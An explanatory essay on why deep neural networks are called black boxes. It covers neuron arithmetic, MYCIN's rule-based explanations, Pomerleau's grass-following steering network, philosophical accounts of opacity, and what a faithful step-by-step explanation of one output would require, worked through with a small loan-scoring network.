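# Why deep neural networks are called black boxes, and whether their outputs can be explained step by step

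## How a deep network produces an output, and where the complaint began

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Critics have called such networks black boxes for more than thirty years. A black box is a system whose outputs anyone can observe, while nobody understands how it reaches them. In its sharpest form the complaint is that a network offers no sequential logic, meaning an ordered chain of intelligible steps, each following from the last, that leads from an input to one particular output. (Engineers use the same phrase for digital circuits with memory, which have nothing to do with the matter.)

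Judging the complaint takes some knowledge of what happens inside a network, and the arithmetic is easier than its reputation.

### Neurons, weights and layers

The basic part is the neuron, also called a unit or node. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a stored number that fixes how much that connection counts, and whether it pushes up or down), adds the results and puts the total through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, use a formula that for an ordinary neuron comes to

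$$o_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\, o_i\Big)$$

where $o_j$ is the activation of neuron j, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and f is a "squashing" function that presses any total into a fixed range. A common choice at the time was $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives values between 0 and 1. Most newer networks use other functions, but the recipe of a weighted sum followed by a bend has survived.

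Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are called "hidden" because their activations are neither the data nor the answer. "Deep" refers to the number of hidden layers.

*Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article for programmers by Klimasauskas, prints all 38 weights of a trained network small enough to work through by hand, with three inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. For inputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the second hidden neuron multiplies them by weights of −15.446, −16.720 and 2.472 and adds the results to a constant of 14.082. Its total is 14.082 − 3.089 − 8.360 + 1.236 = 3.869, which the squashing function turns into an activation of 0.98. The fifth hidden neuron has an activation of 0.51, and the other three are below 0.03. The first output neuron then computes a weighted sum of all five activations and the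 original inputs, and gets a total of 11.84, which becomes 0.99999. The second output is almost exactly 0.

Anyone with a calculator can check each line. The complete record of the arithmetic for one input is called a trace, and every output of every network has one. But someone who followed this trace to the end would still struggle to say why the answer is near 1, or what the 14.082 is for. A table can help with a network this small. Klimasauskas made the third input more or less random, so only two inputs matter, and a table of the output over those two shows blocks of 0s and 1s with borders between them. This kind of table isn't possible for a network with a thousand inputs.

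### Where the weights come from

Training produced the number 14.082; no programmer chose it. A training program starts with random weights, runs an example through the network, and measures the error, which is the gap between the output and the example's label. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Using a method called gradient descent, the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then goes on to the next example. After enough rounds, the outputs are mostly right on the training examples and, with luck and enough variety in the data, on new ones.

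Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method to steer a van. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's paper from the late 1980s, describes the first version of the system. The network took in 1,217 numbers, nearly all from a coarse camera image and a laser range finder, and had one hidden layer of 29 neurons. Of its 46 output neurons, 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed whichever had the highest activation. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, each labeled with the correct direction. After 40 passes through these pictures, the network came within two output neurons of the right answer about 90% of the time on simulated roads that were not in its training data. Training took half an hour, while colleagues who programmed road-following by hand had needed many months to reach similar performance.

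The paper lists as an advantage that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". The black-box complaint begins with the same fact, because programmers who chose the features by hand could say what their code looked for in a picture. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) makes the same point, noting that computers now easily recognise cats in photographs, though no programmer ever found a way to isolate the essence of "catness".

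### Text, one token at a time

A language model is a deep network whose output is a guess about the next piece of text. A program first cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. These pass through the layers. In most current models some of the layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers standing for "bank" can depend on whether "river" came before it. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, typically many thousands of them, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

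$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token k. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be about 72%, 27% and 1%. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole network again. The network first trains by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of existing text. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights further, for instance to make replies that people rate highly more likely.

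An answer of three hundred tokens comes from three hundred runs of the network, so explaining it involves three hundred traces, each depending on the tokens that earlier runs produced. Part of the reason one word appeared and not another may also be a random draw.

### A program that could list its reasons

Most people who find networks opaque are comparing them with a more transparent kind of program, historically the expert system. An expert system stores knowledge as if-then rules that its builders get from human specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on choosing antibiotics for serious infections. Its builders found it useless to ask their medical collaborators for everything they knew. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the builders succeeded by discussing particular difficult patients and encouraging the doctors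 to justify their questions and decisions.

Under Rule 009, for example, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN stored the rule as computer code, but a translation routine could turn any of its rules into English because they were all built from a library of 60 basic elements.

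*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. The program prints a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Then it prints Rule 037, under which those facts, together with an infection from outside hospital, point to one family of bacteria with strength 0.8. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that needs the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down a level, to the source of an established fact. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the point about oxygen, it cites Rule 027. When the doctor asks about the gram stain,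 it prints "You said so", with the number of the question.

All this depended on a record the builders called a history tree. It listed each goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, and why any of those rules had failed. MYCIN could even use the record to explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by showing what had blocked the rules that would have led there. The explanation could hardly misdescribe the computation, since it was a printout of the rules the program had used.

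The facility grew out of a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in code. The group then realized that showing the rule in English might partly justify the program's question to a physician. In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry, who was working on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that a medical program must identify the steps in a deduction and the facts it used, so that an expert could correct them. This was close to a demand for sequential logic, and it came before concerns about deep networks. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

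MYCIN is an imperfect standard, though, because its explanations stopped at the rules. The program did not record why round, gram-negative organisms are likely to be *Neisseria*, or why the rule's strength was 0.8 and not 0.7. A doctor could follow every step but still had to take each one on trust. The retrospective calls the missing layer "support knowledge". Its absence caused the most trouble in teaching, because students did not already know the medicine behind the rules.

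### The complaint, from 1988 to the present

When back-propagation brought neural networks back into fashion in the 1980s, people who knew expert systems immediately noticed that networks were harder to explain. Klimasauskas pointed out that an expert system can look back through its rules and find the ones it activated, while a network holds only numerical weights, from which it is hard to extract a symbolic explanation. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that "all you can see is a big pile of goo" when you look inside a network.

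Both papers offered partial remedies. Klimasauskas changed each input slightly and observed how the output changed. Suppose a credit application scores 0.3, and any score under 0.5 means refusal. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, while switching from renting to owning a home lifts it only to 0.31, so low income is the main reason for refusal. This is useful to the applicant, but it ranks the inputs without showing how the network gets from them to the score, and the ranking applies only to that applicant.

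Mozer and Smolensky removed the neurons that contributed least, hoping that a few rules could describe what remained. One of their test networks had learned to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden neuron handled the rule and another handled the exception. Removing the second neuron would leave a network that one sentence can describe and that gets 15 of the 16 possible cases right. They thought people might sometimes prefer this simpler network. But the sentence describes only the trimmed network, so the original network's exception still needs explaining. Other researchers soon began fitting rules to trained networks from the outside, which has a similar problem.

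The best-known early case is Pomerleau's vehicle. As Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* tells it, in 1991 he was riding in a Humvee that had learned to steer by watching him drive, when it approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He grabbed the wheel in time. (His thesis names a converted Chevrolet van as the main test vehicle; *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* confirms that the system also drove several Humvees.)

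Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), is the better record of what had gone wrong. It examined a network with four hidden neurons that had trained on less than two miles of highway. Grass ran along the left of that whole stretch and appeared as a dark triangle in the top corner of the image. The further left the vehicle drifted, the bigger the triangle became and the more the vehicle needed to turn right, so the triangle was a good guide to steering as long as the grass lasted. When Pomerleau drew the weights as a grid of light and dark squares, the large weights came from the upper corners of the image, and the network largely ignored the centre and bottom. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. In 32 test images with a bright guardrail where the grass had been, the average steering error more than doubled, and Pomerleau judged that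 the network would have driven off that stretch of road and crashed. The magazine credits the discovery to tests with various visual stimuli, but in the thesis much of the explanation comes from the weights.

Knowing the cause allowed Pomerleau to fix the problem. The standard method of adding random noise to the training images made the steering worse, because it blurred the thin lane markings and left the large area of grass intact. He instead added or removed whole patches of the images, mostly near the upper corners, and the network trained on them steered about as well past guardrails as anywhere else.

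This counts against the strongest version of the complaint. "The network steered by the grass, and on the bridge there was no grass" is a short chain of reasons that explains a particular output, and Pomerleau found it by looking inside the network. One of his thesis's central claims is that networks are "not just black boxes". But he concluded that inspecting weights by eye gives only a rough explanation of what a single neuron does. In another of his networks, one hidden neuron looked like a detector for the left edge of the road, except for some large weights from the far right of the image, which he called puzzling. Another neuron responded to roads in two different positions. It was a mild forerunner of the neurons that have troubled later researchers, called polysemantic because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Pomerleau's networks had only a handful of hidden neurons,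 while the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights.

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed insufficient transparency as one of ten objections to the whole approach. Much of the paper concerns things that deep networks could not do at the time, and later systems have made a good deal of it out of date, but the point about transparency does not depend on those predictions. Ordinary programmers give quantities names, such as "last_character_typed", whereas the developers of a network can identify a quantity only by its position, as the activity of a certain node in a certain layer. Marcus thought this was a liability in medicine and finance, where users might want to know how a system made a decision, and an obstacle to debugging. He left open how much it would matter in the long run. Ras,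 van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, wrote that examining how a decision tree reaches its answer, through a series of explicit tests, yields an explanation of the decision, while examining a deep network's inference process does not.

*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) argues more broadly that a network cannot explain its decisions in any way that means something to people, because it handles only numbers and the statistical regularities among them. As stated, this argument would also rule out explanations from MYCIN, which ran on a machine that handled only numbers. MYCIN's internal states could be dependably translated into terms doctors already used because people wrote the states and the terms together. Whether anyone can find such a translation for states produced by training is an empirical question.

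People have since made the same complaint about language models. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine ran its piece about cats beside another titled *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. These models have the same parts that Mozer and Smolensky described, in far greater numbers, but a user can now type "why?" after an answer and get a fluent paragraph of reasons. The exchange looks a lot like a doctor consulting MYCIN, but MYCIN's reply came from a record of the rules it had applied. A language model generates its reasons as more tokens, using the same kind of weighted sums that it used for the answer, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

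## What "black box" means when the network can be inspected

Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in it, run it on a photograph as often as they like, and print the activation of every neuron. So the network is not a "black box" in the ordinary engineering sense of a device that people know only from its inputs and outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) starts from a similar definition, something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the observer, but acknowledges that this definition does not capture the whole problem.

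Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, considers the label "black box" literally false because a network's builders know so much about its architecture and workings. The paper quotes two theoretical neuroscientists, Gao and Ganguli, who in 2015 listed what they knew about artificial networks: all the connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the rule that changed the weights, and all the training data. Nobody has a record like that for an animal's brain. Yet Gao and Ganguli wrote that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us", and that they lacked even a suitable benchmark for such understanding.

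Chirimuuta uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. With a simple linear model of a visual neuron, for example, they know in advance that more light on the region that excites the neuron will raise the predicted response. Someone with a trace of a deep network's computation has the exact calculation but may have no such expectations. De Regt ties intelligibility to the skills and background knowledge of particular scientists, so a network could become more intelligible without any change to its weights.

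### Secrecy, size and unfamiliar quantities

People call a network a "black box" for at least three reasons. They may be unable to inspect its internals, they may find too much there to follow, or they may find nothing there that corresponds to a human concept.

The simplest kind of opacity is lack of access. Customers of a closed commercial service send text and get text back, but the company keeps the weights private. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes models that are too complex for anyone to understand from models that are merely proprietary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats one of her examples, a secret program that courts use to estimate the likelihood that someone will reoffend. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand, so publishing it would remove the opacity. Publication can't do the same for a deep network whose weights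 are already public.

Large networks do too many calculations for a person to check by hand. A network with a billion weights typically needs at least a billion multiplications to process one input. Checking a billion multiplications at one per second, day and night, would take about 32 years. Large language models can have hundreds of times as many weights, and each token requires a new round of multiplications.

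Even someone who spent 32 years on the numbers might not recognise anything in them. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. Weinberg wrote that a good enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and he asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already have those concepts and know what they are looking for, but nobody has a ready-made list of concepts for the inside of a trained network.

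### Opacity to a particular person

Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, but later writers on neural networks often start from the same definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. If R is the set of those elements and K is the set of things that X knows at t, the process is opaque to X whenever

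$$R \not\subseteq K_X(t)$$

A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

This makes opacity relative to a person and a date, which seems right. But a process counts as opaque to anyone who is missing even one relevant element, so most software is opaque to most people. The result also depends heavily on what "relevant" means. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs to accept the theorem and another finds too trivial to mention. Hardly anyone will ever know every multiplication in Pomerleau's steering network, so if all of them are relevant, the network is opaque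 to almost everyone. But Pomerleau already knew in 1992 that the network steered by the grass at the roadside, so if that is the relevant fact, it was not opaque to him.

Humphreys later used another term, "representational opacity", for deep networks. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the problem is that nobody can tell how such a model represents what it is modelling. This is the complaint about missing concepts, which doesn't depend on speed. When researchers pick their own variables from brain scans, such as cortical thickness, other specialists can check the choice against the standards of their field. A network that forms its own variables gives them nothing comparable to check.

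In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Two of them, according to DataEthics.eu, are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third affects experts too. It is a "mismatch" between the high-dimensional mathematical optimisation typical of machine learning and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", as quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Burrell's list helps in choosing a remedy, since disclosure helps against secrecy and education against illiteracy. But "mismatch" combines the problem of size with the problem of concepts, and it may be possible to solve one without the other.

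Most philosophers focus on the experts' problem. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "standard opacity" for cases that depend on what experts can know even after research, not only on what they know today.

### What exactly is opaque

Creel also sets secrecy and illiteracy aside, and asks which part of a system its skilled users fail to understand. There are three possibilities:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
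- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual machine and the actual data.

A person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data, and an engineer who understood both the algorithm and the code would still miss the error. Creel also counts a discovery at Google as an example of run transparency. Researchers there generated images that a network would classify as dumbbells, and the dumbbells had arms attached. The training photographs had probably shown few dumbbells without someone lifting them, which nobody could learn from the code.

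Code written by people can be opaque too. Climate models grow as scientists join separate models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and they contain many kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in the theory. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm its programmers would describe. Cosmologists working on a survey of dark energy ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that were unknown in their field.

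Humphreys suggested in a 2004 book that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that the obstacle is the program's length, not its speed. People can read the logs of a fast program afterwards, but checking a long one could take more than a lifetime. Even a person who checked every step might not know how the steps work together, or how much each one contributed to the result.

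That last point applies to neural networks. Creel accepts that someone could trace every neuron's response to a new image in a small network and predict the final classification. That person would know, in a sense, how the network carries out its algorithm, but not why it classified the image correctly or what the individual neurons contributed, so the network would still lack functional transparency. Creel also objects that following one path through a program does not make the whole program transparent, because the path might be an easy one, such as when an input immediately triggers an error message. This is a good objection to promises to explain a whole system. The demand for a sequential logic is more modest because it concerns one output at a time.

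*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises a different distinction, drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge. "H-opacity" concerns *how* a network learns, meaning how it changes in response to data, and "w-opacity" concerns *what* it has learned. Pomerleau knew how back-propagation adjusts weights, but he had to investigate to find out that his network had learned to follow the grass. Boge believes that only deep networks have w-opacity, and this claim is the most disputed part of his account.

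### Søgaard's test

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which property of deep networks makes them opaque. The answer depends on which of two kinds of opacity is meant. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its weights came from its training data.

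Critics have blamed the opacity of deep networks on five properties. The networks are big. They are continuous, meaning their values can vary smoothly. They are nonlinear, so doubling an input may not double its effect. They are "instrumental", Søgaard's term for relying on internal quantities with no defined meaning. They also learn incrementally, from batches of examples whose order can affect the result.

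To test a property, Søgaard takes a model everyone agrees is transparent, adds the property, and asks whether the model has become opaque. The starting models include a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each input separately and combines the results.

Continuity fails at once, because Naive Bayes already works with probabilities. Nonlinearity fails because decision trees are already nonlinear. Søgaard adds an example in the style of a network, with two rules in succession:

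$$f(x)=\begin{cases}3x+4 & x>30\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}4f(x)+3 & f(x)>15\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An input of 10 gives 10, 20 gives 83, and 40 gives 499. The rule takes a moment to follow, but it isn't mysterious. A chain of a thousand such rules would be hard to follow, and Søgaard attributes that difficulty to size.

Size alone can make a model inference-opaque. Suppose a classifier judges film reviews by their words. It may call a short review positive because four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones, and a reader can check that. A long enough review contains too many of these words for a reader to keep in mind. Even a Naive Bayes model becomes inference-opaque with a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, such as weights). It does not become training-opaque, because anyone can still compute each parameter from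 simple counts in the data.

Incremental training has the opposite effect. A network with only two parameters is easy to run by hand but still training-opaque, because thousands of examples have raised and lowered each parameter, and developers usually do not record the order. Søgaard thinks a complete training history would make the process accessible. But *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns, and suggests that the optimisation methods themselves may be the cause.

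Søgaard's argument is weakest on quantities without defined meanings. Søgaard observes that people combine variables all the time, as when they use mass as shorthand for volume times density, and that a decision tree that uses mass is no harder to read. But physicists chose and named that combination, and the critics' point was that a hidden neuron's combination has no name. Søgaard's better example is clustering programs, which people still tend to classify as transparent even though they sort data into groups that may match no category anyone uses.

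### Four cases

The accounts give different verdicts on cases that have only some of the three problems. In the table, the closed service hides a short formula, the long program is a public climate model, the linear model has a million named inputs with one weight each, and the small network has a few dozen weights. Some of these verdicts apply an account to a case its author did not discuss.

| Case | Humphreys | Burrell | Creel | Boge | Søgaard |
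|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Opaque to customers, not to the owner | Opaque through secrecy | Outside the account | No verdict, since there is no deep network | Transparent to an expert with access |
| Long program written by people | Essentially opaque | Opaque to people who cannot read code; no clear verdict for experts | Structurally opaque, and functionally opaque where kludges have piled up | No verdict, since the program did not learn | Inference-opaque because of its size |
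| Linear model, a million inputs | Essentially opaque if every weight is relevant | Opaque through mismatch | Transparent in structure; the general rule is clear but its content is hard to survey | No w-opacity | Inference-opaque; training-opaque only if the order of examples mattered |
| Small trained network | Depends on whether the neurons' roles are relevant | Little mismatch, since it has few dimensions | Structurally transparent, functionally opaque | W-opaque if nobody knows what it learned | Training-opaque, but not inference-opaque |

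The linear model has the problem of size almost by itself. Its score is

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} w_i x_i$$

where b is a constant. Each input contributes $w_i x_i$, whatever the other inputs are. So a reader can sort the contributions, add them up in groups, and say exactly how the score would change if one input changed. The philosopher John Zerilli, whom Søgaard quotes, would call this model intelligible but not fathomable: people can inspect it piece by piece but cannot contemplate it all at once. Søgaard objects to making linearity the dividing line, because a rule such as "report high confidence if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2" is nonlinear and perfectly obvious. That is a fair objection to the line, but Zerilli has still noticed something that a count of parameters leaves out. If ten inputs dominate the score, the linear model has a short explanation in familiar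 terms. If half a million tiny contributions add up to the score, there may be no short explanation, but every item on the long list still has a meaning.

Small networks are the opposite case, and Søgaard makes a testable prediction about them: "No small models are inference-opaque." In January 2026 the nonprofit Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest one that the team then believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Earlier researchers had tried to fully understand networks that check whether parentheses balance or that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), but the team wrote in *AlgZoo* that the field was not close to fully understanding its models.

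Someone might explain many of a network's outputs without fully understanding the network. But 1,408 parameters would fit on a few sheets of paper, and specialists had studied these networks for more than an afternoon. Søgaard could reply that "small" means a few dozen parameters, but then size alone would not explain the difficulty, because a decision tree with several hundred branches would be tedious to read but each branch would make sense. More likely, unnamed quantities and nonlinear interactions make each other harder to understand, an effect that a test adding one property at a time cannot detect.

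Søgaard anticipates this objection and points to online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of examples. They combine size, instrumentality and incremental learning, yet researchers usually consider them transparent. That last claim is open to dispute, because *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists random forests as black boxes, alongside deep networks.

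### The critique as an argument

Once secrecy is out of the way, the case against deep networks can be written as follows.

1. People understand why a system produced a particular output only if they have a sequential logic for it, with every step intelligible.
2. The trace of a deep network is not a sequential logic, because it has too many steps and its quantities do not correspond to human concepts.
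3. Nobody can produce a sequential logic in any other way that is also faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output.
4. Therefore nobody understands why a deep network produces its particular outputs.
5. People should not rely on a system for serious decisions unless somebody understands why it produces its outputs.
6. Therefore people should not rely on deep networks for serious decisions.

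De Regt's benchmark gives a reason to doubt premise 1. Even without a complete chain of steps, a person understands something about an output if they can predict roughly how it would change with the input, or if they know why the network gave this answer rather than a particular alternative. Defenders of premise 1 can reply that this is a lesser kind of understanding, but that reply is hard to judge until someone specifies what an intelligible step is and how many a person needs.

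Hardly anyone disputes the part of premise 2 about the number of steps; the dispute is over the part about concepts. Some researchers look for neurons, or combinations of neurons, whose functions people can name. They are trying to show that the trace contains more meaning than it seems to, even if the superposition hypothesis is right and networks store features in overlapping sets of neurons.

Premise 3 attracts the most technical work. Some researchers fit a simpler set of rules to a network's behaviour, others trace how its internal features influenced one another to produce an answer, and users of language models often just read the reasoning that the model writes out. Each method produces what looks like step-by-step logic, but that logic may not match what the network did. Søgaard expects a trade-off, as with a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, because a shorter account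 is easier to understand but has to leave out more.

The word "can" in premise 3 is also ambiguous. If it refers only to present methods, better ones could make the premise false as early as next year. Several mathematical arguments are meant to support the stronger reading that no method could ever give short, faithful explanations for networks in general. If these arguments are sound, they support the critique, though it may still be possible to explain many particular outputs this way.

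Premise 5 is about conduct, so evidence about what happens inside networks cannot settle it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes the view that a tool is reliable if it gives the right outputs consistently enough under known conditions. Someone who holds this view could accept that nobody understands these systems and still rely on them.

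## What a sequential logic for one output would have to be

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, asked for "a meaningful sequential logic" that would show how a network produces a specific output, and wrote a program to extract one. The program turns a small network into if-then rules that give exactly the same outputs. Whether such rules answer the complaint depends on what the phrase requires. Four conditions seem necessary:

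1. The steps have an order, so that no step relies on a later one.
2. Each step is intelligible to the person who wants the explanation.
3. Each step follows from the input or from earlier steps by a rule that the explanation states.
4. The whole chain is faithful to what the network did to produce this output.

The steps need not be ordered in time. A computer can calculate the values of all the neurons in a layer at once, and an explanation can cover them in any order.

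Intelligibility depends on vocabulary. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) require terms from people's existing knowledge of the task, such as objects and textures rather than pixels for a picture. They set no limit on length. By their definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, even if it would overwhelm a developer, and so is a very deep decision tree. That is reasonable for a whole system, since nobody has to read it all at once. But someone who wants to know why a bank turned them down needs an explanation they can finish, so in practice people also want the logic to be short. Length is not on the list because how short the logic should be depends on the reader and on how much is at stake.

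The demand for stated rules excludes many things that people call explanations, including Klimasauskas's ranking of the inputs to a credit score and saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the pixels that mattered most. Zhang and colleagues call such explanations implicit because the viewer has to supply the reasoning ("it looked at the ears, so it must have thought this was a cat").

An explanation can be faithful to a network by giving the same outputs, or by also computing them in the same way. The fourth condition concerns the second kind of faithfulness. Two people can add up a restaurant bill in different ways and get the same total, so an account of one person's method would be wrong about the other's.

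### Traces, justifications and training histories

A trace has an order, follows stated rules and is perfectly faithful, but it usually lacks intelligible steps. Cutting it down to the important parts does not necessarily make the steps intelligible. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that finds the few channels in each layer that the network needs to reach the same prediction for one image. They judge the result "more of an activation pattern than a real explanation", since nobody had worked out what the channels stood for.

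A justification gives reasons to believe that the output is true. If a network labels a mole as cancerous, a pathologist can justify the label with a biopsy, but the biopsy played no part in the computation. A justification differs most clearly from a faithful explanation when a network is right for a bad reason. Pomerleau's network often steered correctly by relying on the grass at the roadside, so a faithful explanation of the steering has to mention the grass, even though a good justification would mention the lane.

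The training history explains where the weights came from. For example, researchers can estimate how much a prediction would change if a particular image had been missing from the training data, and so find the images that did most to make the network call a new picture a fish. This helps them find bad data. A sequential logic instead starts from the input and takes the weights as given, just as MYCIN's explanations took its rules as given.

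### A loan application

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what it takes to meet all four conditions. Suppose a bank describes each applicant by an income x and a debt d, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x-d),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;2d-1),\qquad \text{score}=2h_1-h_2$$

and the bank approves the loan if the score is above 0.5. The function max(0, z) leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Engineers call it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and it is one of the commonest replacements for the old squashing functions. A neuron of this kind is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise.

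An applicant has an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.6. Income exceeds debt by 0.3, so h₁ is 0.3. Debt exceeds 0.5 by 0.1, and h₂ is twice that, or 0.2. The score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is not above 0.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

That paragraph is already a sequential logic. It is also the trace, because the neurons in this network happen to have meanings: h₁ is the margin of income over debt, and h₂ is a penalty for heavy debt. Real networks are difficult to explain mostly because their neurons lack such clear meanings, so the trace is not also a sequential logic.

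A second form of explanation does not need names for the neurons. Both neurons are on for this applicant, so each max(0, z) can be replaced by z:

$$\text{score}=2(x-d)-(2d-1)=2x-4d+1$$

The formula gives an exact rule. If any applicant's income is greater than their debt, their debt is greater than 0.5, and 2x − 4d + 1 is at most 0.5, then the bank refuses the loan. The first two conditions come from the two hidden neurons, and the third comes from the output.

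It also gives a contrastive explanation, which says why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it. With an income of 0.9, the score passes 0.5 if 4d is less than 2.3, so the bank would have approved the loan with any debt below 0.575. With the same debt of 0.6, it would have approved the loan for an income above 0.95. Both answers are true, but an applicant who can pay off a small loan and can't get a raise will care only about the first.

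Other applicants need other formulas, depending on which neurons are on.

| Neurons on | Applicants | Score | The bank approves if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | x ≤ d and d ≤ 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| h₁ only | x > d and d ≤ 0.5 | 2x − 2d | x > d + 0.25 |
| h₂ only | x ≤ d and d > 0.5 | 1 − 2d | Never |
| Both | x > d and d > 0.5 | 2x − 4d + 1 | x > 2d − 0.25 |

Each row is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the whole network reduces to one weighted sum. Using a formula outside its region gives wrong scores. If the applicant cut the debt from 0.6 to 0.2, the formula for both neurons would predict a score of 2.0, but the real score would be 1.4 because h₂ would be off.

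The collapsed formula also loses the network's intermediate steps, which makes it harder to understand than the trace for this applicant. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) splits such a formula into the contribution of each input, which here would be 1.8 from income, −2.4 from debt and a constant of 1. The split is exact, but the network never computed −2.4. Half of it comes from the margin and half from the penalty. The constant of 1 is left over from the penalty's starting point and has no meaning for the applicant.

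### Facts that guarantee the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of input facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. It can be a single fact. A debt of 0.7 is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because even the highest possible income of 1 gives a score of only 2 − 2.8 + 1 = 0.2. A debt of 0.6 is not, because an applicant with that debt and an income of 1 scores 0.6 and gets the loan. For the applicant with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.6, the only sufficient reason is the two facts together.

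*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the formal definition of a sufficient reason, for classifiers whose inputs have a limited number of possible values. It also requires the set of facts to be minimal, meaning that removing any one would break the guarantee. Without this requirement, a reason could include irrelevant facts. The definition comes from logic, where a minimal set of facts that guarantees a conclusion is called a "prime implicant". Sufficient reasons were earlier called "PI-explanations", according to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023).

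Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the complete list of input facts always guarantees the output, and one can remove facts until no more can be removed without losing that guarantee. For a photograph, the remaining list may still contain thousands of pixels.

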